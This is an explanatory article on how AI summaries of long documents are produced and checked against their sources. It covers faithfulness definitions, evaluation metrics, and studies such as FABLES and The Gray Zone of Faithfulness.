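# Checking AI summaries of long documents against their sources

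## How AI summarises long documents, and the two directions of checking

An AI summary is a short text that a language model writes to stand in for a longer one, called the source. People ask for summaries of novels, meeting transcripts, patients' records, court files and committee reports, usually because they do not have time to read the source. A claim is any one statement in the summary that a person could judge on its own as true or false to the source, and it is faithful, roughly, if the source supports it. Language models sometimes write claims that the source does not support. A summary has to leave out nearly all of the source, but models occasionally leave out something the reader needed. Checking a summary for either error means reading at least some of the source, which is the work the reader wanted to avoid.

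### Tokens and context windows

Language models process text in small units called tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens are about 75 words of English, so a novel of about 120,000 tokens is about 90,000 words long. That is an ordinary length for a novel; the 26 recent books that Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) used in *FABLES*, a study of AI summaries, averaged 121,000 tokens. The conversion is rough because models split text differently. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, a million tokens are about 750,000 words on some Claude models and about 555,000 on newer ones, so the same novel would take up about 160,000 tokens on the newer models.

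The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can work with in one request, including both the user's input and the model's output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. In 2021 the GPT-3 models of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, and in 2023 GPT-4 usually had one of 8,000 tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 now has a window of a million tokens in chat, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000 for that model, of which the input can fill at most 922,000. A million tokens is about eight English novels of average length, according to Google's *Long context*. A model may still make poor use of a text that fits in its window, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows.

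### The whole text at once, or parts merged

With a window that size, the simplest method is to put the entire source into the request and ask for a summary. Any sentence of the summary can then draw on any passage of the source, or on several passages that are far apart.

When a user uploads a whole document, the model may not receive all of it. Some systems cut the text off where the context window ends, so the last chapters never reach the model. Others use retrieval, in which software picks out the passages that look relevant and loads only those. Anthropic explains that the "projects" feature in Claude works this way. Retrieval suits a question about one detail better than a summary of the whole document.

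The other method, hierarchical merging, comes from the time of small windows. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a GPT-3 model to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise those summaries, and so on up to a single summary of the whole. Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, describe the simpler version that followed, which needs no special training, only a set of prompts. It goes like this:

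1. Software cuts the source into chunks that fit the window.
2. The model summarises each chunk.
3. Software joins neighbouring summaries together, up to a length limit, and the model summarises each joined text.
4. Step 3 repeats until one summary remains.

*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) uses chunks of 8,000 tokens, which would divide the 120,000-token novel into fifteen chunks. If each chunk's summary is 1,000 tokens long, the fifteen summaries together are too long for one 8,000-token request, so the model merges eight of them into one text and the other seven into a second, then merges those two texts. This takes eighteen requests in total, and only the first fifteen contain any of the novel's original text.

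Suppose the model confuses two brothers in the first round. In the next round, the mistake is part of the input, nothing marks it as wrong, and the passage that would correct it is absent. Ou and Lapata warn that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations, meaning content that the model has made up. Their remedy is to give the model passages of the original text along with the summaries it merges. Omissions also carry through, so if the first-round summary of chapter nine leaves out a death, no later round can put it back.

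Chunks also lack context, since a late chapter may make little sense without the earlier ones. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by giving the model its earlier summaries along with each new section. Chang and colleagues tried a variant called incremental updating, in which the model revises one running summary as it reads the chunks in order.

Merging does make checking easier in one way, because it leaves a record of intermediate summaries. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who doubts a fairly isolated fact in the final summary can trace it back through these to the original passage. A model that takes in the whole text at once leaves no such record unless the user asks for one.

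Summarising a single novel rarely requires merging partial summaries any more, but a court file or a set of medical records can still exceed a million tokens, and some models have smaller context windows. Ordinary chats can also involve a related process that users don't see. When a long conversation nears the limit, Anthropic has Claude summarise the earlier messages to make room. A summary requested late in such a conversation may therefore be based partly on another summary.

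### From summary to source, and from source to summary

Whichever method produced it, a summary can be wrong in two ways, and finding each takes a different kind of work. An invented example will show the difference. A city council's committee publishes a report of 120 pages on a flood, and a model condenses it to three sentences:

> The Marsh Lane pumping station failed during the storm of 3 February. Poor maintenance caused the failure. The committee recommends replacing both pumps by 2028, at a cost of £4 million.

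Checking from summary to source means asking whether the source supports each claim. The three sentences make five claims: the failure and its date, the cause, the recommendation, the deadline and the cost. On page 12 the committee describes the failure on 3 February, and its final chapter contains the recommendation, the deadline and the cost, so those four claims are faithful. The claim about the cause is not, because the committee writes on page 31 that it found no evidence of poor maintenance and that debris had blocked the station's water intake.

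Checking from source to summary means asking whether the summary kept each important point in the source. Suppose a council officer who has read the report names four such points: the station failed in the storm, debris blocked the intake, both pumps need replacing, and two other stations have uninspected intakes of the same kind. The summary includes the failure and the need to replace the pumps. It omits the true cause and the warning about the other two stations, which is arguably the most urgent point in the report. Checking the summary's five claims would not reveal that the warning is missing, because all five could be correct without it.

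*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the two directions "summary-to-document verification" and "document-to-summary alignment", and uses a language model to carry out both through questions. In the first, the model draws questions and answers from the summary and compares the answers with those found in the source. In the second, it draws questions from the source and counts how many can be answered from the summary. That count includes questions the summary answers wrongly. For example, the three-sentence summary gives a wrong answer to "What caused the failure?", so the cause would be counted as covered. *QuestEval* (2021), an earlier question-based method, has the same limitation in its measure of coverage, acknowledged in its paper. Checking whether the reader will come away with the right cause therefore requires both directions.

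The two jobs also start very differently. A checker working from summary to source begins with a short, complete list of five claims. Finding the passage that settles a claim may take a long search, but the checker knows from the start how many searches there will be. The summaries that Kim and colleagues studied averaged about 600 tokens and 24 claims, while the novels were about two hundred times as long.

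When checking from source to summary, the checker starts with the 120-page report and no list of the facts the summary should contain. Someone has to read the report to make that list and decide which facts are important, and two careful readers may disagree. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, avoided this problem by choosing Formula 1 motor racing, where pit stops, tyre changes and finishing positions are recorded as data, so a program can list every checkable fact that a good account of a team's decision should contain. No such data exists for committee reports or for most other things people want summarised.

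### The measures that studies use

Precision is the share of a summary's claims that the source supports. For the flood summary, this is four out of five, or 0.8. Recall is the share of the source's important points that the summary contains, here two out of four, or 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it stays low if either is low. For this summary, it is 0.62.

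Precision and recall are paired because a summary can score high on precision alone by saying very little. Santillana gives the example of a text that contains only one safe fact. Cutting the flood summary to its first sentence raises its precision to 1.0 but lowers its recall to 0.25 and its F1 to 0.4.

Not all papers define these terms the same way. In *ARC* (2025), a study of coverage in long-document summaries, precision is the number of important facts covered divided by the total number of facts in the summary, so a true but trivial claim lowers it. Ou and Lapata use a measure that compares the facts in a summary with those in an expert-written summary rather than with the source. To interpret a precision of 0.8, a reader therefore needs to know what the researchers counted and what they compared it with.

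Researchers also use these measures to grade checkers, human or automatic. Precision is the share of claims flagged as unfaithful that are unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the checker caught. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide because unfaithful claims are usually the minority. If 5 claims in 100 are unfaithful, a checker that approves every claim is right 95% of the time but catches none of the unfaithful ones. *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (2019) gives a medical example of a model that always reports a rare disease as absent, which has high accuracy but is useless. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of faithful claims the checker passed and the share of unfaithful claims it caught. The checker that approves every claim then scores 50%, no better than a coin toss. Kim and colleagues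 instead report separate F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims.

Rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the same items. Spearman's and Kendall's are the common kinds. The value runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). It ignores the size of the scores, so an automatic checker that scores every summary far too high can still have a rank correlation of 1 with human judges.

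Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, measures how much more often two annotators (people who judge claims for a study) agree than they would by chance, as a fraction of the maximum possible improvement over chance. If both call 90% of claims faithful, they would agree on 82% even if each assigned labels at random. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%.

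### Why word overlap does not measure faithfulness

For years researchers graded summaries mostly by a quicker method, counting words. The standard score, ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), measures how much a summary has in common with a reference summary, usually one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with or without gaps. As *ROUGE 2.0* (2018) explains, a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.30 means that the summary captured 30% of the reference, but the summary may still be good if it uses different words. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) found that every paper that introduced a new summarisation model at the main computational-linguistics conferences of 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used only ROUGE.

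Suppose the reference for the flood report contains the sentence "The committee found no evidence of poor maintenance at the station." A summary that repeats this sentence without the word "no" gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.95, although it means the opposite. "Members saw nothing wrong with how staff had looked after the pumps" is a fair paraphrase, but it gets 0.09 because the only word the two sentences share is "the". *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) describes the first failure in general terms, noting that a small change can make a sentence false while the high overlap of the surrounding words masks the error.

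A deeper problem is that ROUGE doesn't use the source. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) point out in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* that if the reference and the AI summary contain the same unsupported statement, the match raises the ROUGE score. BERTScore, a later measure, compares words by meaning rather than spelling, so it scores paraphrases more fairly. It still needs a reference, and *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) counts both measures as unable to detect factual inconsistencies. Long documents often have no reference summary. Someone would have to read all 120 pages of the flood report to write a good one, and the council would then have little need for an AI summary.

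## What counts as a faithful claim

The flood summary's claim about poor maintenance was easy to judge because the committee had written that it found no evidence of poor maintenance. Other claims are harder to judge, and the verdict on the same sentence varies between studies that define "faithful" differently.

### Faithful and true

A claim is faithful if the source states, implies or entails it, and unfaithful if the source contradicts it or does not support it. A faithful claim can still be false. Suppose the storm struck on 2 February and the committee wrote 3 February by mistake. A summary that gives the date as 3 February is faithful to the source despite the error. If a model writes "2 February" because it has picked up the right date elsewhere, the claim is true but unfaithful. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the simpler example that "water is odorless" is an unfaithful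 summary of a passage stating that water has a smell.

A silent correction counts as an error because someone who reads a summary wants to know what is in the report. A councillor who quotes the committee as giving 2 February would be misquoting it. The correction also hides the committee's mistake, which might be a reason to doubt its other dates. A better summary would give the report's date and add that it seems to be wrong. Faithfulness and truth also need different checks, since the report alone shows what the committee wrote, while finding the true date may require weather records.

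People who build tests for AI errors sometimes confuse truth with faithfulness. An answer that is right but adds a true detail missing from the reference answer is true but not faithful to the reference. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people label 900 AI answers to general-knowledge questions for truth, then had seven language models label the same answers. In most comparisons, the models agreed better with the human labels when the prompt asked whether an answer was true rather than whether it was supported. The study used short answers, not summaries, but a prompt like "check this summary for errors" also leaves unclear whether the model should check for truth or faithfulness.

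### Stated, entailed or implied

Papers differ on how much support a claim needs from the source. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) uses a fairly generous definition from an earlier project on summaries of science fiction stories. A claim passes if the source does not contradict it and it is "directly stated, heavily implied, or logically entailed". *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) requires entailment, which means the claim must be true whenever the source is. Its written definition therefore excludes claims that are only heavily implied.

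Suppose the flood report says, "The pumps stopped at 9 p.m. and stayed off until 5.10 a.m., ten minutes after engineers had cleared the intake." Three claims based on this sentence would be judged as follows.

| Claim | Only "stated" counts | "Stated or entailed" | "Heavily implied" also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pumps stopped at 9 p.m. | faithful | faithful | faithful |
| The pumps were off for more than eight hours. | unfaithful | faithful | faithful |
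| Clearing the intake got the pumps running again. | unfaithful | unfaithful | faithful |

The committee never wrote that clearing the intake restarted the pumps, and the engineers might also have replaced a fuse in those ten minutes, but most readers would still conclude that it did. A summary made of these three claims has a precision of 0.33, 0.67 or 1.0, depending only on which definition of faithfulness is used. The strictest definition is not much use for summaries, because condensing a text usually means combining several statements into a new one. The loosest accepts more of what a reader would want, but each annotator has to decide what "heavily" means.

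### Contradicted, or merely unsupported

Logicians write D ⊨ c when a document D supports a claim c, and D ⊨ ¬c when it supports the claim's opposite. Often the document supports neither. If the flood summary mentioned two earlier failures at Marsh Lane but the committee wrote nothing about them, the document would neither support nor contradict the claim. The claim would be unfaithful, though it might well be true. A checker can show a contradiction by pointing to one passage, such as the one on page 31 about maintenance, but no single passage shows that the document never mentions the earlier failures.

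Many papers instead use the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", following *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). An intrinsic error misuses material from the source, and an extrinsic error adds material that isn't there. This is close to the split between contradicted and unsupported, but an intrinsic error can be unsupported without being contradicted. For example, the paper classes as intrinsic a summary that called the politician Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, which the article neither supported nor contradicted. Bao and colleagues later used "intrinsic" to mean contradicted, so rates from different papers may not be comparable.

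Maynez and colleagues had annotators judge one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries written by models of that time contained unfaithful content. Most of it was added information, and over 90% of the additions were false. The annotators also found unfaithful content in 77% of the sentences BBC journalists had written for the same articles, slightly more than the 73% for the best model. The journalists' sentences were introductions, which often contained facts that the rest of the article didn't repeat, and the researchers presumed those facts were true. The rate of unfaithful claims can therefore differ greatly from the rate of false ones.

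### Inference, background knowledge, ambiguity and motive

A summary can safely include some inferences. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a summary that correctly said there were three fugitives in a news story, although the article never gives the number. The model had in effect counted them. The article entails the number, so the claim is faithful under any definition that accepts entailment.

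Claims that draw on background knowledge are harder to classify. Ding and colleagues give the example of an article on the golfer Jack Nicklaus, who first wore "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A model wrote that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. Anyone who follows golf would read this as a paraphrase, since the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but the article doesn't explain that. Maynez and colleagues argue that a summary may add background knowledge if it is true. But the reader then can't tell which parts came from the source. Suppose a patient's record lists metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors also prescribe for other conditions, and the summary describes the patient as diabetic. That is a reasonable guess, but the patient may never have been diagnosed with diabetes. It seems safer to call such claims unfaithful unless they rely only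 on knowledge a reader needs to understand the language. It is still unclear whether that exception covers the Nicklaus summary, because "green jacket" is arguably golf's word for a Masters title.

An ambiguous sentence can be faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another. In another example from Ding and colleagues, a summary describes a chemical plant moving out of the Chinese city of Xiamen "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this sentence if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move.

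Motives in fiction are difficult for a different reason. Two careful readers can disagree about a motive without either having missed a passage. In a novel, a woman might burn a letter an hour before her sister comes home, and a summary might read "she burns the letter to protect her sister". If the narrator gives that reason, the claim is faithful. If the woman has spent six chapters keeping bad news from her sister, the novel perhaps heavily implies that reason. If the letter would also have revealed her own debts, protecting her sister is one interpretation among others. The summary could avoid the problem by reporting only that she burns the letter, but the reason may be what the reader most wanted to know.

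### Findings restated too broadly

A summary can also get each fact of a research article right and still make its conclusion wider than the researchers did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested ten models on this, released between 2023 and early 2025. They collected 4,900 summaries, of which 4,300 were of abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 600 were of full medical articles. They then coded whether each text contained a broad conclusion of any of these kinds:

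- A generic is a statement about a whole category with no "some", "most" or number, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A present-tense finding drops the link to one sample. In one abstract, coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats, and in the summary it "does not significantly increase" them.
- An action-guiding conclusion turns a result into advice, as when support for a Mediterranean diet became a diet that "should be considered".

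A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them as a check, and the kappa values ran from 0.79 to 0.95. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The summaries of those same abstracts contained many more:

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
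| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse, and the researchers can only speculate about why. They also compared three models' summaries of the full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for a professional digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' summaries, which did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure. The experts were writing for other doctors, and other human writers, such as a university press office, might have done worse.

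Changing "was" to "is" was enough to count toward these percentages, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader wording, so the percentages are not rates of false claims. In a follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two models to rate how widely 18 research findings applied, on a five-point scale. The wording had a modest effect, with past-tense versions scoring 0.36 points lower than generic ones across the whole sample. Psychologists and biomedical researchers read generics more narrowly than laypeople did, so an expert checker could pass a sentence that lay readers will take too broadly. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 read generics more broadly than laypeople did. When asked how best to word a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its responses, compared with 6% for the human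 participants.

Models may also be poor at catching this kind of error. In *Sci2Pol* (2025), a test built on policy briefs about scientific papers, models often labelled overstated claims as fully supported. Which part of an article counts as the source also matters. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model read the main result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. That study covered only one model and a few journals, but a summary could match an abstract and still overstate the paper.

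### The decision tree of *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*

Ding and colleagues designed a set of labels to deal with most of these cases. Their annotators label each sentence of a summary using the source, D, and knowledge of the world, E, which excludes knowledge of the language. The questions amount to this:

1. Does the sentence contain a fact? If not, as with "would you like to learn more?", the label is No-Fact.
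2. Does D entail the sentence? If every event, relation and state in it has an equivalent in D, the label is Explicitly-Supported. If the reader has to infer some of it, the label is Implicitly-Supported. An example is "this is not the first time" in a summary of an article that mentions an earlier case.
3. Does D contradict the sentence? Then it is Contradicting. One summary gave the boxer's-style "eighth defence" of a fighting title to the challenger, when the source gave it to the champion.
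4. Do D and E together entail the sentence, although D alone does not? Then it is Out-Dependent, like the claim about the Masters. The annotator has to cite a reliable web page as evidence.
5. If none of these applies, the sentence is Fabricated.

If a sentence has several plausible readings, the annotator goes through the questions for each. When the readings lead to different labels, the annotator keeps them all and calls the sentence Ambiguous, as with the chemical plant.

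The scheme assumes that D and E never conflict, so it doesn't cover the corrected storm date. Taken literally, the definitions would label that claim Contradicting. Ding and colleagues also tell their automatic checkers to accept wording weaker than the source's and to treat stronger wording as Fabricated, so an overgeneralised finding would fail. A more questionable rule lets a summary state as fact whatever the source quotes from a named speaker. That may be acceptable for news, but a summary of a court file could then present a witness's accusation as established fact.

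The researchers applied the labels to 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries of short documents. Of these sentences, 61% were Explicitly-Supported, 13% Implicitly-Supported, 12% Fabricated, about 3% Contradicting, 9% Out-Dependent and under 1% Ambiguous. For GPT-5, 6% of sentences were unfaithful and another 16% were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, so its error rate rises from 6% to 22% if these doubtful cases count as errors.

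The documents came from *FaithBench*, so Ding and colleagues could compare their labels with the earlier ones. All the *FaithBench* annotators had accepted a sentence that dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, although the passage mentioned only that it was the prize's 46th year. Another sentence wrongly stated that a golfer had tied a record with two holes-in-one. The record was five by all players on one day, but three of the four annotators had given the sentence a label meant for borderline cases.

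Automatic checkers did best on the clear cases. GPT-5, with access to the web pages the annotators had collected, reached a balanced accuracy of 83.6%, while smaller models trained for the task scored between 53% and 66%. All the general-purpose models missed most of the Ambiguous and Out-Dependent sentences, and they usually labelled the Out-Dependent ones as faithful. This is probably because they fill in the missing step, such as what a green jacket means, from their training without marking it as missing.

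### Whether faithfulness is too subjective to measure

If trained people cannot agree on which claims are faithful, a faithfulness score depends partly on who judged the claims. Most of the eleven *FaithBench* annotators were specialists in AI errors, yet when they worked alone their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 claims from 14 collections used to test automatic checkers and found that at least 9.1% were ambiguous and 6.7% were mislabelled. After they removed the ambiguous claims and corrected the mislabelled ones, one checker fell from second place to fifth.

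Mislabelling is a different problem from subjectivity, and people can fix it by looking again. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had two new judges re-examine 141 news summaries from two collections. In each case, two models and the original human label had not all agreed. Where both models disagreed with the label, the judges sided with the models in 71% of cases in one collection and 87% in the other, though they could see the models' reasons, which may have swayed them. The judges used their own definitions of an error and still agreed with each other on 88% and 83% of the summaries. However, they called most of the summaries unfaithful, so they would often agree by chance. Corrected for this, their agreement is a kappa of roughly 0.57 in both collections, if each judge used the two labels about as often as they appear in the final verdicts.

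Annotators can disagree even about which cases are doubtful, which is a problem for the common suggestion that a separate label for those cases would let them agree on the rest. Bao and colleagues found this when they tried two such labels, "benign" for additions that a reader would accept and "questionable" for claims on which people might differ. On a scale similar to kappa, agreement was 0.748 for the clearly faithful and clearly unfaithful summaries, 0.679 when benign cases counted as faithful, and 0.58 with questionable cases as a third class. Ding and colleagues plausibly blame the vague definitions of those labels, and their own definitions are much more exact. But they report no figure for agreement, so their study can't show that exact definitions solve the problem.

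Annotators agree closely when doubtful cases are left out. In *LongNovel* (2026), which filtered out ambiguous and subjective cases, two annotators reached kappas of 0.82 to 1.00 on different kinds of error in summaries of novels. Someone checking a real summary has to deal with those cases too.

This evidence suggests that the objection holds for a minority of claims. The 0.748 in *FaithBench* is fairly good given that Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic checkers disagreed, and most of the sentences in Ding and colleagues' collection closely restate the source. The doubtful minority still matters when models make few clear errors. In *FaithBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten models when only clear, unwelcome errors counted, and joint seventh when benign and questionable ones were included. Much of the doubt is about added background knowledge, and whoever commissions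 a check can settle that in advance by deciding whether to allow it. A hospital would probably forbid it, though a sports desk might allow it. Researchers who can't know what a summary is for could report the rate under both rules.

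## Claims that depend on the whole source

How much of the source a checker has to read depends on the claim. A checker can find out when the Marsh Lane pumping station failed from one sentence on page 12 of the flood report, but has to read all 120 pages to establish whether the committee ever criticised the council's contractor. Most research on claims that depend on the whole source uses novels and short stories, in which authors seldom state their main points.

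### One passage, several passages or the whole text

The table gives five claims that a summary of the flood report might make, some of them new.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The station failed on 3 February. | The sentence on page 12 | A different date on page 12 |
| Two other stations could fail in the way Marsh Lane did. | The finding on page 31 that debris blocked the intake, plus the later passage on the other stations' intakes | A passage showing that those intakes have a different design |
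| The committee never criticises the contractor. | All 120 pages | One critical sentence |
| Debris was the main cause of the flooding. | Every passage about a cause, weighed against the others | A cause to which the committee gives more weight |
| The report's theme is the neglect of old equipment. | Many passages, none of them decisive | A reading of the whole report on which neglect is a side issue |

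One passage is enough to confirm that an event happens in a document, or to refute a claim that it never does, but showing that it never happens requires checking the whole document. For example, one AI summary that Kim and colleagues collected said that Patricia, a character in the novel *Yellowface*, confronts another character, June, about a manuscript. A reader of the book objected that Patricia never confronts June, which no single passage can prove. A checker therefore can't know in advance whether one passage will settle a claim about a single event, because that depends on whether the event is in the source.

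How much of the source a checker needs also depends on its wording. If the committee writes "the main cause was debris", that sentence is enough, unless the committee contradicts itself elsewhere. Novelists rarely state things so directly. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the mystery *How to Solve Your Own Murder*. The claim is that Emily Sparrow, who disappeared in 1966, was pregnant with John's child. The chapters set in 1966 leave open which of two men was the father. Emily's baby grew up and had a daughter, Annie, and late in the book John tells Annie that he is her grandfather. A checker needs both parts of the novel to confirm the claim. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled it false, on the grounds that the text never explicitly names the father.

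Karpinska and colleagues asked annotators how much text they would need to settle 121 pairs of claims about eight books. One or two sentences were enough for 12% of the pairs, and a single longer passage was enough for another 40%. The remaining 48% required reasoning over the whole book. This category includes both claims like the one about Emily and claims about the book in general. Readers wrote most of these claims for a test, so the percentages may differ for claims in an ordinary summary. *PRELUDE* (2025), another test of long-text reasoning, requires scattered evidence because a task that one passage can settle mainly measures whether a model can find that passage.

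### Readers who already knew the book

Checking claims about a whole book requires someone who has read it, and paying people to read novels just to check summaries is expensive. For *FABLES*, Kim and colleagues instead recruited 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure, and used the books they named. Most of the 26 books came out in 2023 or early 2024, and two were slightly older. One of the books, *The Wager*, is history.

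Testing on recent books matters because a model may have learned about a famous one in training. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that two models wrote from the full text with summaries they wrote from memory. The summaries from the full text were usually ranked higher, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few other classics, the ones from memory often were. The judges were language models, so the ranking is tentative, but a test on *Hamlet* would not show how well a model reads.

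Five models summarised each book in February 2024 by hierarchical merging, which gave 130 summaries. GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 claims. An annotator who had read the book, and could search its text, gave each claim one of four labels:

- Faithful: the claim reflects the book accurately.
- Unfaithful: the claim misrepresents the book.
- Partial support: the book bears out some of the claim.
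- Can't verify: the annotator could not decide.

Annotators also gave reasons and quoted evidence where they could. One person judged all five summaries of each book, which took about eleven hours per book. For two of the books, a second reader judged 115 of the same claims and agreed with the first on 91% of them (kappa = 0.62).

| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Faithful | Partial support | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
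|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 7% | 2% | under 1% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 16% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 13% | 11% | 4% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 17% | 11% | 3% |

These models are long out of date, so the rates don't describe current ones. The rates also reflect differences in set-up, since Claude 3 Opus could take in most of the books whole while three of the others worked through chunks of about 1,500 words. Chunk size can't fully explain the differences, though, because GPT-4 with small chunks did as well as GPT-4 Turbo with large ones. Even at a rate of 91%, a summary of 23 claims contains on average two that are not fully faithful. Only four of the 130 summaries consisted entirely of faithful claims.

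Kim and colleagues sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by subject, leaving out 42 for which the annotator's reason was unclear. The most common subject, at 38.6%, was a state, such as a character's traits or a relationship. One summary of the fantasy novel *Divine Rivals* described Roman Kitt as under pressure from his father to join the family business, but in the book the father bribes people to get Roman his dream job. Events made up 31.5%. Causes and motives made up 11.2%, and claims about the narrative as a whole, such as calling a largely linear story non-linear, made up another 11.2%. The other 7.5% were about what characters think or feel.

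The researchers also recorded what it took to refute each claim. For 36.8%, the book contradicted the claim directly, as when a summary called a relationship a brief affair but the couple were married in the book. For 50.2%, refuting the claim required indirect reasoning. For instance, a summary of *The Guest* said that two characters, Alex and Jack, bond over their shared experiences. The reader objected that they had none, because Jack comes from a rich and privileged home and the little we learn about Alex's life is nothing like that. No single line contradicts the claim, so a checker has to know both characters. The rest required subjective judgement (7.2%) or information from outside the book (5.7%).

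The 50.2% covers more than errors that require combining passages, because the researchers also counted an objection as indirect when the reader argued only that nothing in the book supported the claim. In a separate analysis, such objections made up 19% of the total. With either kind of error, the checker can't simply point to a sentence. Direct evidence was enough to refute 47% of the false claims about events but only 17% of those about the narrative as a whole.

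### What the 130 summaries left out

The annotators also wrote a general comment on each summary, and Kim and colleagues coded these comments by type of omission. The table gives the percentage of each model's summaries that received a complaint.

| Omission | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 52 | 81 | 65 | 85 | 65 |
| Events | 33 | 58 | 38 | 65 | 38 |
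| Details | 17 | 38 | 35 | 35 | 38 |
| Characters | 4 | 23 | 8 | 8 | 23 |
| Relationships | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Themes | 13 | 15 | 4 | 15 | 19 |

Some of the omissions were serious. One summary left out all three of a novel's main antagonists. Another did not mention that two characters, Carver and Roman, are the same person. The researchers counted this as a missing detail, although it is a large part of the plot. A reader of a different book complained that none of the claims mentioned its recurring metaphors of water, pools and beaches.

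The percentages are probably too low, because annotators wrote whatever came to mind and did not try to list everything missing. For the same reason, the researchers recorded only whether a comment mentioned each type, not how often. A missing event is also easier to notice and name than a missing theme, which may partly explain why events have by far the highest percentage. Claude 3 Opus, the most faithful model, had 91% of its claims rated faithful, but readers found something important missing from about half of its summaries.

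Readers also complained about balance. At least a fifth of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus focused too much on the end of the book. Merging caused another problem when the last chunk of a book held only the acknowledgements and the author's biography. GPT-4 Turbo turned a brief mention of one fantasy author's social media accounts into a parallel plot about an Instagram influencer, a TikTok creator and two other modern city-dwellers.

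### When the right citation is the whole book

The annotators in *FABLES* found quoting evidence harder than reaching a verdict. One wrote that it was easy to judge a claim that a book grapples with "the scars of colonialism", but not easy to find a passage that proved it. Another could have used 20 or 30 quotations for some of the broader claims. A third wrote that for claims about style and intent, "an accurate citation would be the whole book". So someone who has read a book may know that a claim about it is true but be unable to prove it to someone who hasn't.

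Literary critics support claims about whole novels with quotations, but each quotation illustrates a view that the critic formed by reading the book. Someone who sees only the quotation can't tell whether ten other passages support the opposite view. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model can supply such a quotation when given the novel and a piece of criticism with the quotation removed.

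Kim and colleagues tested how well models check claims when given different amounts of the source text. They asked models to call each of 723 claims about seven of the books true or false. Annotators had labelled 654 of the claims faithful and 69 unfaithful. In one version, the models were given the quotations that the annotator had picked. In another, they were given five passages found by BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. In the third, they were given the entire book.

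| Model and evidence | F1 on unfaithful claims | Unfaithful claims caught, of 69 | Faithful claims wrongly rejected, of 654 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, annotator's quotations | 0.26 | about 57 | about 315 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five retrieved passages | 0.25 | about 41 | about 219 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, entire book | 0.39 | 28 | 48 |
| Claude 3 Opus, entire book | 0.58 | 41 | 31 |

The approximate counts follow from the F1 scores on faithful and unfaithful claims, and the exact ones come from the researchers' tally of verdicts.

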